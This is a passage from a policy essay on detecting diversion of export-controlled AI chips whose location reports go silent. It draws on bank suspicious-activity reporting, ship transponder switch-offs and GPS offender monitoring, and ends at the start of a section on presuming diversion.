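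The time a needless report takes is also in dispute. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a Bank Policy Institute survey in which banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. Much of that time probably goes into the investigation, which the bank has to do before deciding whether to file. The only time that matters to that decision is the extra time filing takes compared with closing the case, and closing a case also takes time if the bank writes a justification for examiners.

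The reporting fee has the least evidence behind it of the three remedies. It would also be hard to defend politically after the first time a bank failed to report a terrorist in order to avoid the fee. Raising the dollar threshold is simpler, but it would remove reports about small sums, including well-founded ones, and leave weak reports about large sums.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators issued guidance meant to reduce banks' least useful compliance work. Under the guidance, cash transactions near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a SAR, and banks don't have to document a decision not to file. In terms of the crying-wolf model, this makes not filing less work relative to filing, without changing any fine.

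The other two answers concern a long-standing misunderstanding. In 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time this suggestion turned into an expectation that banks would separately review every customer they had reported. FinCEN has now clarified that neither the review nor the 90-day schedule is mandatory. Banks have good reason to treat even an optional step as required when they are penalized only for missed cases.

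A larger change, proposed in April, is still pending. Under FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026), the agency generally wouldn't take enforcement action against a bank that had set up a proper program, unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" in running it. This is close to the safe harbor that Takáts suggested. The agency would also consider whether the bank had supplied highly useful information, so the rule would reward good reports as well as excuse isolated mistakes. According to FinCEN, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained when announcing the proposal that Washington had long asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork".

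The Federal Reserve followed in July with a matching proposal for the banks it supervises, which emphasizes "systemic" flaws over "isolated" ones (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*). In late October FinCEN's rule was still a proposal, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether the rule would make supervision smarter or weaker. No results are available yet to settle that debate. SAR filings rose by about 8% in 2025, but the October guidance came too late to affect that figure much.

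### What carries over to chipmakers

If a chipmaker could be fined for missing a diversion but not for a needless report, its safest policy would be to report every silent chip. The pressure to over-report would be stronger than it is for banks, because software could forward each alert to BIS at almost no cost. Nearly all the reports would be false alarms, as in the earlier example of a million tracked chips, and BIS would learn nothing from them that it couldn't learn from the raw tracking data.

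One solution is to require chipmakers to investigate before each report. For example, a chipmaker might have to contact the chip's holder, ask for shipping or repair records, and tell BIS what it received. Like Takáts's fee, this would discourage needless reports, but it would also give BIS useful information. The report should also state how many chips are involved and what kind of alert they raised, so that BIS can distinguish between a single missed check and a quick reply from a landmark in a forbidden country.

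Contacting a chip's holder could warn a smuggler. Banks have a similar problem, because they are not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious-activity report. According to Morrison Foerster, regulators confirmed in a joint statement in September 2026 that banks may still ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds. A chipmaker could likewise ask for a repair record without mentioning that it had reported the chip.

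BIS should find it much easier than FinCEN to give feedback, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips, whereas about 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN. BIS could tell each company how every investigated report turned out, and the company could use the results to adjust its criteria. BIS would also have to inspect a random sample of the alerts that looked harmless, because otherwise the company would never find out which of those it had been wrong to dismiss.

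Inspections also remove one of the main difficulties in Takáts's model, which assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided whether to report. A chip is a physical object with a serial number, and the chipmaker can keep the timing data and the holder's explanation. BIS could therefore judge whether the company decided reasonably on the evidence it had, even if the chip turned out to be in Shanghai. A company that expected this would have less reason to report everything. Physical checks don't always settle the matter, though, as the dispute over Megaspeed's missing chips shows.

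A low rate of follow-up should worry BIS more than it worries FinCEN, because the argument that unused reports may become useful later is weaker for chips. SARs gain value because thousands of institutions may report on the same person over many years. Most reports about a given chip would come from one company, and if BIS reads a report two years late, a forbidden user may have spent those two years training models on the chip. Old reports could still help identify a buyer or freight company that keeps appearing in them.

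The biggest difference is that a chipmaker profits from the sales it would have to report. Takáts treats banks as honest informants whose only costs are monitoring and paperwork. That assumption is too favorable to some banks, but a chipmaker has much more to lose by reporting a single customer the size of the Bangkok firm mentioned earlier. In the example above, a bank reports its high-signal transactions once the fine exceeds $240,000. If each report also cost a chipmaker $1 million in profit from future orders, the fine would have to exceed about $240 million. Lowering fines, as Takáts recommends for banks, could then lead the chipmaker to report nothing.

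A chipmaker could also over-report small customers while under-reporting large ones. It would lose almost nothing by reporting a small reseller that is unlikely to order again, but a great deal by reporting one of the large buyers that dominate the known smuggling allegations. BIS might therefore receive thousands of reports and still not hear about the most important cases, so a high number of reports would not be evidence that a company was being open.

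A safe harbor for chipmakers would need stricter conditions than one for banks. BIS could commit not to penalize a company for an isolated missed diversion if the company followed agreed criteria and let auditors review the alerts it had closed. Auditors would check the largest customers' alerts most often. Penalties for deliberately hiding a diversion would still have to outweigh the profit from the sale.

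## Whether a chip's silence is evidence of diversion

A chipmaker that has to investigate before it reports will spend much of its time on chips that have stopped responding. Silence is evidence of diversion only if diverted chips go silent more often than other chips.

Suppose 80% of diverted chips and 2% of lawful chips have not replied for 30 days. The likelihood ratio of a 30-day silence is then 80% divided by 2%, or 40. If smugglers have diverted 0.5% of all chips, the odds of diversion are 1 to 199 before considering the silence. Multiplying by 40 gives odds of 40 to 199, or a probability of about 17%. The silence makes diversion more than 30 times as likely, but about five out of six of the silent chips are lawful.

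Both percentages are invented. Companies could measure the 2% at undisputed sites, but the 80% is harder to check because nobody has a representative sample of smuggled chips. Some of them would keep replying, for example if the holder sold them to a forbidden buyer without moving them. But this uncertainty matters less than it seems, because even if every diverted chip went silent, the ratio would rise only from 40 to 50, whereas cutting the share of lawful chips that go silent from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 400.

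At a site that its owner has declared to be air-gapped, every lawful chip is silent. The ratio is then 80% divided by 100%, or 0.8, so silence lowers the probability of diversion from 0.5% to 0.4%. A reply from such a site would be unexpected. The declaration itself may still be evidence of diversion, since a smuggler has an obvious reason to make a false one. If 5% of diverted chips and 1% of lawful chips were registered at air-gapped sites, the declaration would have a ratio of 5. Multiplying that by the 0.8 for silence gives a ratio of 4 and a probability of diversion of about 2%.

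### Absence of evidence

If a reply would be evidence that a chip is in place, a missing reply is evidence that it isn't. A holder who objects that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is right only in the sense that a missing reply doesn't prove the chip is missing, as the 17% shows.

In the first example, 98% of lawful chips and 20% of diverted chips reply at some point in the 30 days, so a reply lowers the probability of diversion from 0.5% to about 0.1%. Silence must therefore raise it, because the probabilities after a reply and after silence, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 0.5%. The rise is much larger than the fall because only about 2.4% of chips are silent.

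Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence when the check would have found nothing either way. If a landmark was out of service all week, the missing replies are not evidence about any chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a more serious case from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A clean inspection of a declared facility is poor evidence that a country has no secret ones, because the declared facility can look the same whether or not they exist.

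### How the ratio changes as silence continues

Lawful chips come back online as staff finish repairs, power returns and boxed chips are installed. The table below uses invented shares for the lawful chips still silent. It keeps the silent share of diverted chips at 80%, assuming that a smuggler who takes a chip offline leaves it offline. The last column again starts from 0.5%.

| Silent for at least | Share of lawful chips | Likelihood ratio | Probability of diversion |
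|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6% | 13 | 6% |
| 7 days | 4% | 20 | 9% |
| 30 days | 2% | 40 | 17% |
| 90 days | 1% | 80 | 29% |
| 1 year | 0.8% | 100 | 33% |

Each ratio replaces the one above it, so it would be a mistake to multiply them. Waiting from day 30 to day 90 only doubles the odds. Waiting from day 90 to the end of the year adds very little, because most of the lawful chips that are still silent by then are scrapped or air-gapped and will never reply. If the chip really has been diverted, a forbidden user gains nine more months with it. (Real figures would also have to allow for recent diversions, since a chip that smugglers took last month can't have been silent for a year.)

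Asking for records can be much more informative than waiting. Suppose paperwork accounts for seven out of eight lawful chips that have been silent for a year, which leaves 0.1% of all lawful chips silent and unexplained. If smugglers had no paperwork, a year of unexplained silence would have a likelihood ratio of 800, and the probability of diversion would be about 80%. If they forged records for half of their silent chips, the ratio would be 400 and the probability about 67%. A silent chip *with* paperwork would then still have a 22% chance of having been diverted, so records can clear a chip only if they are hard to forge.

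### Optional and required reporting

A figure as low as 2% is plausible only where owners must keep their chips reporting. Nvidia's original system was opt-in, and Nvidia described its data as "customer managed and customizable", so owners could decline the software or change what it sent. If 60% of lawful chips and 98% of diverted chips never reported, diverted chips would be only 1.6 times as likely as lawful ones to be silent, and silence would raise the probability of diversion from 0.5% to 0.8%.

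Making reporting a condition of sale would make a chip's silence stronger evidence of diversion, mainly because lawful owners would install the software and repair it when it broke, so fewer of their chips would be silent. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds could have this effect, but only if customers expect consequences for ignoring it.

The Chip Security Act might not require every chip to answer pings. In the version that Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department chooses among several acceptable security mechanisms, and one of them is periodic on-site audits or inventories. The registry would need to list which check applies to each chip. Otherwise, it would count chips covered by audits alone as silent when no reply was due.

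IAPS also discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip or limit some of its capabilities if nobody could verify its location. A smuggler would then gain much less by taking a chip offline. Silence could still mean that the chip was missing, but it would be weaker evidence that a forbidden user was making much use of it.

### Ships that stop broadcasting

The best-measured parallel to a silent chip is a ship whose signal goes missing. Many ships carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity and position by radio to prevent collisions. Satellites and shore stations also pick up these signals, but they miss many, and crews sometimes switch the transponder off. Crews can generally do so without penalty, according to *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*, published by Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit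 that tracks fishing fleets.

In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) tried to separate deliberate switch-offs from poor reception, using more than 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They first kept only gaps of at least 12 hours that began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas where satellites typically received more than 10 messages per vessel per day. This removed gaps caused by crowded coastal waters, the switch from shore stations to satellites, and changes in the number of satellites overhead.

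They then classified a gap as a suspected switch-off if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap. A ship whose strong signal suddenly disappears is more suspicious than one whose signal satellites could barely detect. Similarly, a chip's silence would be more suspicious if the chip had answered every check until then and other chips at the same site still answer.

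The method found 55,368 suspected switch-offs, which hid up to 6% of fishing vessels' time in the waters studied. On a labeled test set built from another satellite company's data, 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate, and it flagged 3.72% of the innocent gaps. Because the researchers chose a rule that favored avoiding false alarms, the method caught only about 47% of deliberate switch-offs, a figure implied by the paper's combined accuracy score. Dividing 47% by 3.72% gives a likelihood ratio of about 13.

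These figures also imply that about a third of the gaps in the test set were deliberate. With a base rate that high, a ratio of 13 gives a precision of 86%. If only 0.5% of the gaps had been deliberate, the same rule would have had a precision of about 6%. An enforcement agency therefore can't expect 86% precision from a similar rule for chips.

A deliberate switch-off may also be legal. Welch and colleagues found that switch-offs were common near refrigerated cargo ships, which can collect catches at sea, and near the boundaries of national fishing zones. Both patterns could indicate illegal activity. But tuna vessels also switched off near pirates, and trawlers did so in rich waters, probably to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. One vessel switched off its own transponder but left one running on its fishing gear, which revealed it transferring its catch to a cargo ship. Both ships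 had permission for the transfer. The researchers could not determine which switch-offs were illegal.

Chip owners may have similar motives. A cloud company might not want Nvidia to know how busy its clusters are, and could remove the software for that reason alone. The Alaskan trawlers in the study disappeared from public AIS data, but US authorities could still follow them through a separate, mandatory system that competitors can't see. A chip owner with a genuine need for secrecy could likewise report to BIS or an auditor instead of the chipmaker.

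Later work shows how much the filters matter. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) counted time lost to technical gaps as well as deliberate ones. Gaps hid 6–19% of fishing activity in that region between 2017 and 2022, but deliberate switch-offs accounted for only 11–16% of the hidden activity. Technical problems such as poor satellite coverage caused most of the rest.

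*Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) describes a model meant to produce alerts quickly enough for a coast guard to act on them. The model predicts from a ship's last 25 messages whether another will arrive within 10 minutes. The researchers chose 10 minutes after consulting experts. A longer wait leaves fewer missing messages to consider, and waiting an hour instead of a minute cut the number by a factor of 10. Out of 2.25 million cases in which no message arrived, the model flagged 8,868, or about one in 250.

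The model predicted whether a message would arrive with more than 99% accuracy. Bernabé and colleagues couldn't measure how accurately it detected deliberate switch-offs, because they knew of no labeled data. Their best confirmation came from a group of about 50 fishing vessels that repeatedly stopped transmitting beside Argentina's national waters, sometimes for days. A report by the conservation group Oceana described the same behavior.

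Global Fishing Watch now includes suspected switch-offs among 11 indicators of illegal fishing, and its *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* lists them separately from other unexplained gaps. According to its *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Insights*, one signal alone rarely confirms wrongdoing, but a suspicious gap followed by a meeting with a blacklisted vessel is more worrying. For chips, a 30-day silence with a likelihood ratio of 40 might coincide with an order too large for the customer's power supply. If the order had a ratio of 5 and was independent of the silence, the combined ratio would be 200, and the probability of diversion would rise from 17% to about 50%.

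### Comparing a silent chip with its neighbors

An average rate of lawful silence can mislead when conditions vary from place to place. Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies*, dealt with this by comparing each ship with others nearby. They used a month of data from more than 400 vessels in the Arafura Sea, between Australia, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, to estimate p, the chance of receiving a signal from a ship in a given hour. The probability of a gap of L hours is then:

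p × (1 − p)^L

A 12-hour gap has a probability of about 0.01% where satellites receive ships' signals in half of all hours, and about 2.8% where they receive them in only one hour out of ten. The model also compares each gap with the ship's own record, so it doesn't keep flagging a ship with a faulty transponder.

A low value means the gap would be unusual for a ship with nothing to hide. It is not the probability that the crew switched off the transponder, which also depends on how common deliberate switch-offs are and what they look like. Several of the ships the model ranked as high-risk had known links to illegal fishing, but others were tugs, pilot boats and military vessels.

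### Hard cases

A chip that has never been switched on has no record of its own, so the verifier must rely on its delivery date and the rest of its order. If nearly all chips stolen in transit and 10% of lawful chips are still silent 90 days after delivery, a stolen chip is about 10 times as likely as a lawful one to be silent at that point. If 950 chips from an order of 1,000 are running, the 50 silent ones may well be spares, but it would be much harder to explain 500 silent chips that way.

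The holder of a boxed chip can also switch it on to show that it hasn't been diverted. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could check serial numbers first and then verify a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically. A holder's failure to produce the chip would be much stronger evidence of diversion than the chip's silence.

When every chip at a site stops replying at once, a verifier has no neighbors left to compare them with. Ford and colleagues consider this kind of case the main limitation of their model, which might treat silence as normal if every ship in an area stopped transmitting. The verifier would need outside information, such as whether another customer's chips in the same building were still replying.

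A longer silence is also stronger evidence of diversion. The earlier estimate of five or six outages a month across 20 sites comes to about 330 in five years. Suppose that smugglers empty one of those sites in the same period. When a site first goes silent, the odds are 330 to 1 that the cause is an ordinary outage. If only one outage in 100 lasts a week, there is a 23% chance that smugglers have emptied a site that is still silent after a week.

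Ordinary hardware faults would produce the same pattern of silent chips as a coordinated scheme to take one chip from each of fifty sites. If the sites held 100,000 chips in total, the replacement rate on the Delta supercomputer would imply about 37 permanent losses a month, with anything from 13 to 81 consistent with the data. A smuggler would also need access to all fifty sites. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the broad goal of enforcement is to disrupt large smuggling rings, and scattered single chips are a poor sign of one. They would deserve more attention if the same repair company had visited every site.

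Silence after a firmware release is weak evidence of diversion at first. If a faulty release silences 10% of lawful chips, the ratio falls from 40 to 8, and the probability of diversion is about 4%. Silent chips are best compared with other owners' chips that received the same release. Once a fix is available and most of those chips are responding again, the ones that remain silent become suspicious again. This matters because a smuggler could remove chips on the day of a release to hide them among the failures.

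A chip may also go silent and return with different delays. If every chip at the site shows the same change, the owner has probably changed internet providers. If only the eight chips in one server do, that server may have moved, and the verifier should time it from several landmarks. The length of the gap limits how far the server could have moved. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Johor, more than four hours by airliner, so a server that was silent for two hours can't have been taken there.

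The methods developed for ships could easily miss what may be the most suspicious case, a customer whose chips have all been silent since delivery. Comparing the customer with its own record would make the silence look normal. Looking for gaps wouldn't help either, because a gap can begin only after a first report. The same problem is common at sea. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* used radar images to find ships whether or not they were broadcasting, and found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems.

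A chip registry could avoid this problem because it would list the chips that should be reporting. Suppose that 2% of customers are fronts for smugglers, and that six months after delivery, 90% of the fronts and 1% of lawful customers have connected none of their chips. A front is then 90 times as likely as a lawful customer to be completely silent, and the probability that a completely silent customer is a front is about 65%. This probability applies to the customer as a whole and does not depend on how many chips it has, because a single dispute with the reseller over who should enroll the chips could explain why all of them are silent.

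## How lost signals are handled in GPS monitoring of offenders

Parole and probation officers have years of experience with trackers that stop reporting. Some people who are awaiting trial or have left prison must wear an ankle monitor. When the monitor stops reporting, an officer has to decide whether the wearer has fled or is in a basement with a weak signal.

### How an ankle monitor reports

A GPS ankle monitor calculates its position from satellite signals and sends it over the cell phone network to a data center. Software there compares the position with the zones the wearer must stay in, such as home at night, and the zones the wearer must keep out of, such as the area around a victim's house.

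The National Institute of Justice's voluntary *Criminal Justice Offender Tracking System Standard* (2016) sets minimum requirements for these devices. A monitor must be able to record a position every minute and upload its data every 15 minutes. Inside a building like an ordinary house, 90% of positions must be within 30 meters of the true location. At one position a minute, a monitor that meets the standard could therefore record 144 positions more than 30 meters off for a wearer who stays home all day.

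Some people wear a simpler radio-frequency bracelet, which shows only whether they are at home. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Adult Probation Electronic Monitoring Program*, which covers Chicago, uses both radio-frequency and GPS monitoring to enforce curfews.

A wearer in the wrong zone is like a chip whose location check contradicts the registry. A monitor that loses its GPS fix but can still use the phone network is closer to an inconclusive check, because its messages show that it works but not where it is. A monitor with no phone connection is like a silent chip. A cut strap resembles a failed attestation, because the positions the monitor reports may be accurate but no longer the wearer's.

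### Events and notifications in California

The most detailed figures come from California, where researchers compared 258 high-risk sex offenders who wore GPS monitors on parole with 258 similar parolees who didn't. The table covers one year and 257 of the monitored parolees.

| Event | Recorded | Sent to a parole agent | Median duration | Closest chip result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a required zone | 17,961 | 1,868 | 3 minutes | Contradicted |
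| Inside a forbidden zone | 290 | 195 | 4 minutes | Contradicted |
| Low battery | 2,363 | 1,442 | 45 minutes | None |
| Strap or device tamper | 3,944 | 3,365 | 2 minutes | Failed attestation |
| No GPS fix | 4,033 | 76 | 9.5 hours | Inconclusive |
| No phone connection | 1,545 | 158 | 9.7 hours | Silent |

The parolees wore their monitors for about 241 days on average, so each parolee generated a notification roughly every nine days. An agent with the maximum allowed caseload of 20 closely watched parolees would have received just over two notifications a day.

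Lost GPS fixes and lost phone connections made up nearly a fifth of the events but only 3% of the notifications. California's rules didn't require a notification for a lost GPS fix, because wearers constantly go in and out of places that satellite signals can't reach. A lost phone connection triggered a notification only if it outlasted a grace period, whose length the state keeps secret. Only 202 of the 1,545 lost connections did, so the grace period prevented 87% of the notifications they would otherwise have triggered.

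But only 150 of those 202 long silences led to a notification. The rules changed during the year, and the researchers thought programming and data-entry mistakes might also have contributed. An agency can evidently miss about a quarter of the silences it wants reported without anyone deciding to ignore them.

The durations also suggest that one waiting period can't suit every kind of alert. A ten-minute wait would remove most zone events, which may be trips to a corner shop. Most lost signals lasted about as long as a night at home or a day at work, so the wait would have to be at least that long to remove them.

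### How many alerts are real

The California researchers had no data on what caused each event, so they couldn't calculate how many notifications concerned real violations. A rough figure comes from Cook County, where a University of Chicago research lab that provided software and analysis to the sheriff's monitoring program found that more than 80% of the GPS vendor's alerts were false positives. Someone had to review each of these by hand. Fewer than 20% of the alerts were real, which is near the top of the 3–20% range suggested earlier for chips.

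Gaylene Armstrong followed 154 sex offenders in Maricopa County, Arizona, for two and a half years. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, she found that faulty alerts took up a disproportionate share of probation officers' time. Her article, *Examining GPS Monitoring Alerts Triggered by Sex Offenders*, argues that reducing unnecessary alerts would free staff and money for managing cases. Real violations were more likely to involve tampering, such as cutting off the bracelet, which ended the tracking when it was most needed. Diverted chips may follow the same pattern, since a smuggler has a strong reason to disconnect a chip before moving it.

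Counts of lost signals are harder to interpret. The Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group critical of monitoring, reports in *Not an alternative* that Wisconsin lost the GPS signals of 864 people about 57,000 times in May 2017. That is more than two losses per person per day, over 30 times California's rate. Wisconsin probably counted brief losses that California's system didn't record. The group calls all of Wisconsin's losses false alarms, but a lost signal takes up an officer's time only if the officer is notified. If 2% of the losses had led to a notification, as in California, officers would have received about 1,100 notifications that month.

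### From a lost signal to an arrest warrant

Procedures differ between agencies, but the response to a lost signal usually goes through the same steps:

1. The system waits in case the signal returns. The National Institute of Justice standard treats communications as lost after an hour. Monitors that report continuously must then be able to alert the agency within four minutes.
2. Staff signal the monitor. Under the standard, it must be able to beep or vibrate to get the wearer's attention, and to send its position and status within three minutes of a request. A monitor with no phone connection won't receive the request.
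3. An officer calls the wearer, who may only need to charge the battery or step outside.
4. If the wearer can't be reached, an officer visits the home or contacts relatives.
5. If the wearer is gone, the officer seeks an arrest warrant.

A cut strap gets a faster response. The monitor must register the cut within five seconds and report it to the data center within three minutes.

Agencies set their own time limits for the later steps. Since 2013, Colorado has required parole officers to respond to a tamper alert within two hours. CBS News reported in 2026 that in Cook County, a wearer who is in the wrong place for three hours commits a "major violation", and the alert goes to a judge at any time of day or night. The limit was previously 48 hours.

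Some agencies involve the police much earlier. Under the protocol of Tennessee's Department of Children's Services (DCS), staff are to notify law enforcement of a dead battery, a lost GPS signal or a gap in messages from a young person's monitor, as well as of unauthorized movement.

The federal standard also includes an optional test for deliberate interference. Testers wrap one monitor in aluminum foil and leave another unwrapped, then cut off the GPS signal to both. Within five minutes, the wrapped monitor has to report possible shielding, and the other has to report only that it has lost its location. Unlike an unplugged chip, a monitor can send these reports because it has its own battery and can still use the phone network during the test.

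### The Colorado case

Evan Ebel left a Colorado prison on parole on January 28, 2013, four years early because officials made a mistake. He checked in by phone every day for more than six weeks, according to East Idaho News' *Evan Ebel’s Ankle Bracelet Failed Days Before Colorado Killings*. Westword reported that his bracelet was a radio-frequency model for enforcing curfews. It could show that he had left home but not where he had gone.

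The company that operated the bracelet sent the parole division a tamper alert at 1:54 p.m. on March 14. CBS News, citing parole records, reported that officials left Ebel a message that night telling him to come in two days later for a repair, but The Gazette's *DOC changes parole policy in wake of Clements killing* says that no officer tried to call him until March 16. Ebel never replied, and his daily calls stopped.

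On March 17, Nathan Leon, a pizza delivery driver, was found murdered. Officers first visited Ebel's home on March 19 and found that he had taken a large amount of clothing. A few hours later, a gunman killed Tom Clements, the head of Colorado's prison system, on his doorstep. The state issued a warrant for Ebel's arrest on March 20, and he died the next day after a shootout with deputies in Texas, according to CBS News' *Suspect in Colo. prison chief's death slipped ankle monitor*. Authorities believe Ebel killed both men.

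The alert reached the parole division promptly, so the equipment had worked. But a tamper alert could also mean a dead battery or another malfunction, and officers trusted Ebel because he had a job, attended treatment and passed his drug tests. KRDO, a local television station, reported that the officers expected him to call.

Whether they should have been more alarmed depends partly on how common tamper alerts were, and the official figures conflict. Parole officials told CBS News that 1,500 bracelets produced 817 a month. At that rate, the average bracelet would produce one every eight weeks, and Ebel's first alert came after about six and a half weeks. But according to The Durango Herald, corrections documents showed only about 600 tamper alerts in six months, out of 89,000 alerts of all kinds. That would be one per bracelet every 15 months on average, which would make an alert much stronger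 evidence that something was wrong. Officials may have counted different things, but an agency can't judge how serious a tamper alert is without knowing how often it gets them.

The missed phone calls should have counted for more than they did. Ebel had called every day since his release and stopped on the day of the tamper alert. A faulty bracelet would explain the alert but not the missed calls, so the combination was far more worrying than two tamper alerts would have been.

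Colorado's 212 parole officers handled about 15,000 alerts a month, according to MPR News' *AP Impact* (2013), or about 71 each. Even with the higher count, only about four of each officer's alerts would have been tamper alerts. The officers had time to respond quickly to every tamper alert, but not to every alert.

Colorado adopted this distinction three weeks after Clements's death, when it introduced the two-hour rule for tamper alerts. A corrections spokeswoman told reporters that the agency couldn't respond that quickly to every alert, and that many did not indicate a parole violation. Colorado doesn't appear to have published any measurement of how well the rule worked. If officers had learned on the afternoon of March 14 that Ebel was missing, they would have had more than two days to look for him before Leon's murder was discovered, though they might not have found him.

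MPR News also describes a case with much more frequent warnings. Bessman Okafor, who was awaiting trial for a home invasion, broke his curfew 53 times in one month without any response. Prosecutors say that during one of these absences he shot three people and killed a 19-year-old who was due to testify against him.

Los Angeles County had a similar problem on a larger scale. Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms* describes thousands of false alerts a day, which some probation officers ignored. Dozens of people went unmonitored as a result, and officers sometimes took a long time to discover that someone had removed a device.

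### People jailed over faulty alerts

In other places, officers believed the alerts too readily. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism reported in 2013 that false alerts had put people in jail, disrupted their families and cost them jobs. Five years later, it reviewed state and county records, interviewed 16 people who had worn the monitors, and found that the problems remained. By then, the number of people on monitors and the program's cost had roughly doubled, but lawmakers had not followed through on calls to study the system.

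A Chicago case shows how hard it can be to disprove an alert. According to WTTW News' *Designed to Reduce Cook County Jail Population*, a judge sent a man named Matthews back to jail after his monitor indicated that he had left home. His lawyer says the judge refused to watch her video of him at home at the times of the alleged violations. The judge could not comment on a pending case. If her account is right, the court trusted a GPS reading over direct evidence of where he was.

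Many decisions in Cook County never reached a judge. Chicago Appleseed's *Cook County Electronic Monitoring Review* complains that the sheriff's staff decided whether to send people back to jail, even though many alerts were false. The group campaigns against electronic monitoring, but the lab's figure of more than 80% supports its point about false alerts.

Illinois later required prosecutors to prove intent to convict someone of escape for a monitoring violation. According to Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*, this change has reduced the number of charges and lets people dispute false alerts without going straight to jail.

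### What agencies changed

California's pilot program in San Diego began with so many equipment problems that agents spent most of their time calling parolees, checking that they hadn't cut off their monitors, and replacing straps. By late 2008, most agents in the statewide program said they rarely or never had trouble with charging or failed units, but 37% said they still frequently or always had problems with GPS drift, in which a monitor reports a position some distance from the true one.

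Monitoring still took more work than ordinary supervision after the equipment improved. In the same survey of 153 agents, 89% said that GPS took more time. Cook County's *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022) likewise found that the switch to GPS, along with a growing caseload, had increased the workload of the county's staff.

Agents already prioritized the alerts they received. In the California survey, 91% said they responded within 30 minutes when someone entered a forbidden zone, compared with 82% for a strap tamper and 57% for a lost phone connection. These are the agents' own estimates, and no one checked them against the monitoring logs.

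*Sex Offenders Monitored by GPS Found to Commit Fewer Crimes*, an article on the California study, recommends a monitoring center to screen alerts before they reach agents. Cook County had such a center, an out-of-state call center, and the University of Chicago lab warned that false positives could distract the call center's staff, too, from more serious alerts. A center saves officers' time, but the total work falls only if there are also fewer false alerts.

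The California study measured the effect of GPS monitoring as a whole. Over a year, 14% of the monitored parolees were arrested, compared with 26% of the others. The monitored parolees spent an average of 5 days hiding from their agents, and the others spent 22. A tracking system can evidently change behavior despite many needless alerts. The study did not test filters or response times separately, so it can't show which of them helped.

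Cook County's sheriff stopped accepting new participants into the monitoring program in April 2025, and the courts took over. Cutting the county's limit for a major violation from 48 hours to three probably adds fewer false alarms than one might expect from so large a cut, because innocent zone violations tend to be short. In California, half of them ended within about three minutes. A three-hour limit on lost signals would add many more false alarms, since more than half of California's signal losses lasted over nine hours.

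Faster alerts are useful only if someone can find the wearer. CBS News reported that Cook County already considered the man accused of killing police officer John Bartholomew in 2026 AWOL from monitoring. In October, after the murder of a transit worker, the county's chief prosecutor called the monitoring system broken, according to CBS News' *Cook County State's Attorney Eileen Burke says murder of CTA janitor proof*.

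### How chips differ from people

A parole agent knows each wearer, and California limits each agent to 20 people. At that ratio, a million chips would need 50,000 officers, about a hundred times the number of people BIS employed in the early 2020s. The comparison makes more sense if each wearer corresponds to a customer rather than a chip. One official could get to know 20 cloud companies well enough to notice when one behaved unusually, even if they had 100,000 chips between them.

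An officer can also phone the wearer and order him to come in. BIS or a chipmaker can call a data center, but the person who answers may not know where a particular server is, or may have sold it. Asking the holder to ship a chip to a US embassy, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, is the nearest equivalent to ordering the wearer to report in person.

The federal standard also requires ankle monitors to store at least 10 days of unsent data and to keep it even if the battery dies. When the connection returns, an officer can see where the wearer went while it was lost. A chip that comes back online can only show its current location.

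A chip agency usually has more time to respond to an alert than an agency monitoring offenders. Leon and Clements were killed within five days of Ebel's alert, whereas a forbidden user needs weeks or months to get much value from a stolen chip. Waiting a day or two for a repair does less harm, although it may give a smuggler time to move the chip out of a country where officials could have seized it.

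A false alert in offender monitoring can also send a person to jail, while a question about eight silent GPUs may take an employee an afternoon to answer. An agency can reasonably ask that question on much weaker evidence than it would need to arrest someone, but it would need stronger evidence to disable the chips or halt the company's orders.

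## Who should have to explain a silent chip

Suppose a server with eight GPUs in Johor has been silent for 30 days. By the earlier estimate, there is about a 17% chance that smugglers have diverted it. Lawmakers have to decide who must investigate and what happens if the silence is never explained.

### Four possible rules

- *Nobody has to act.* The owner can unplug the server without consequences, so unplugging is also the smuggler's safest move.
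- *Someone must ask.* Nvidia or another verifier contacts the owner, who has to answer.
- *Someone must tell BIS.* The seller or owner reports the server to the agency, which decides what to do next.
- *BIS presumes diversion.* The agency treats the server as diverted unless the owner shows otherwise.

The choice of rule matters most when there is too little evidence to show what happened to the chip. Suppose the owner says it scrapped the server and lost the paperwork. Under the second and third rules, BIS would have to prove diversion before penalizing anyone for it, and it probably couldn't. Under the fourth, the owner would lose the case.

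Lawyers distinguish a burden of production, a duty to provide evidence, from a burden of persuasion, which falls on whoever loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A rule can impose the first without the second. For example, BIS could fine an owner for failing to answer a question about a silent server without concluding that the owner had diverted it.

### The case for presuming diversion

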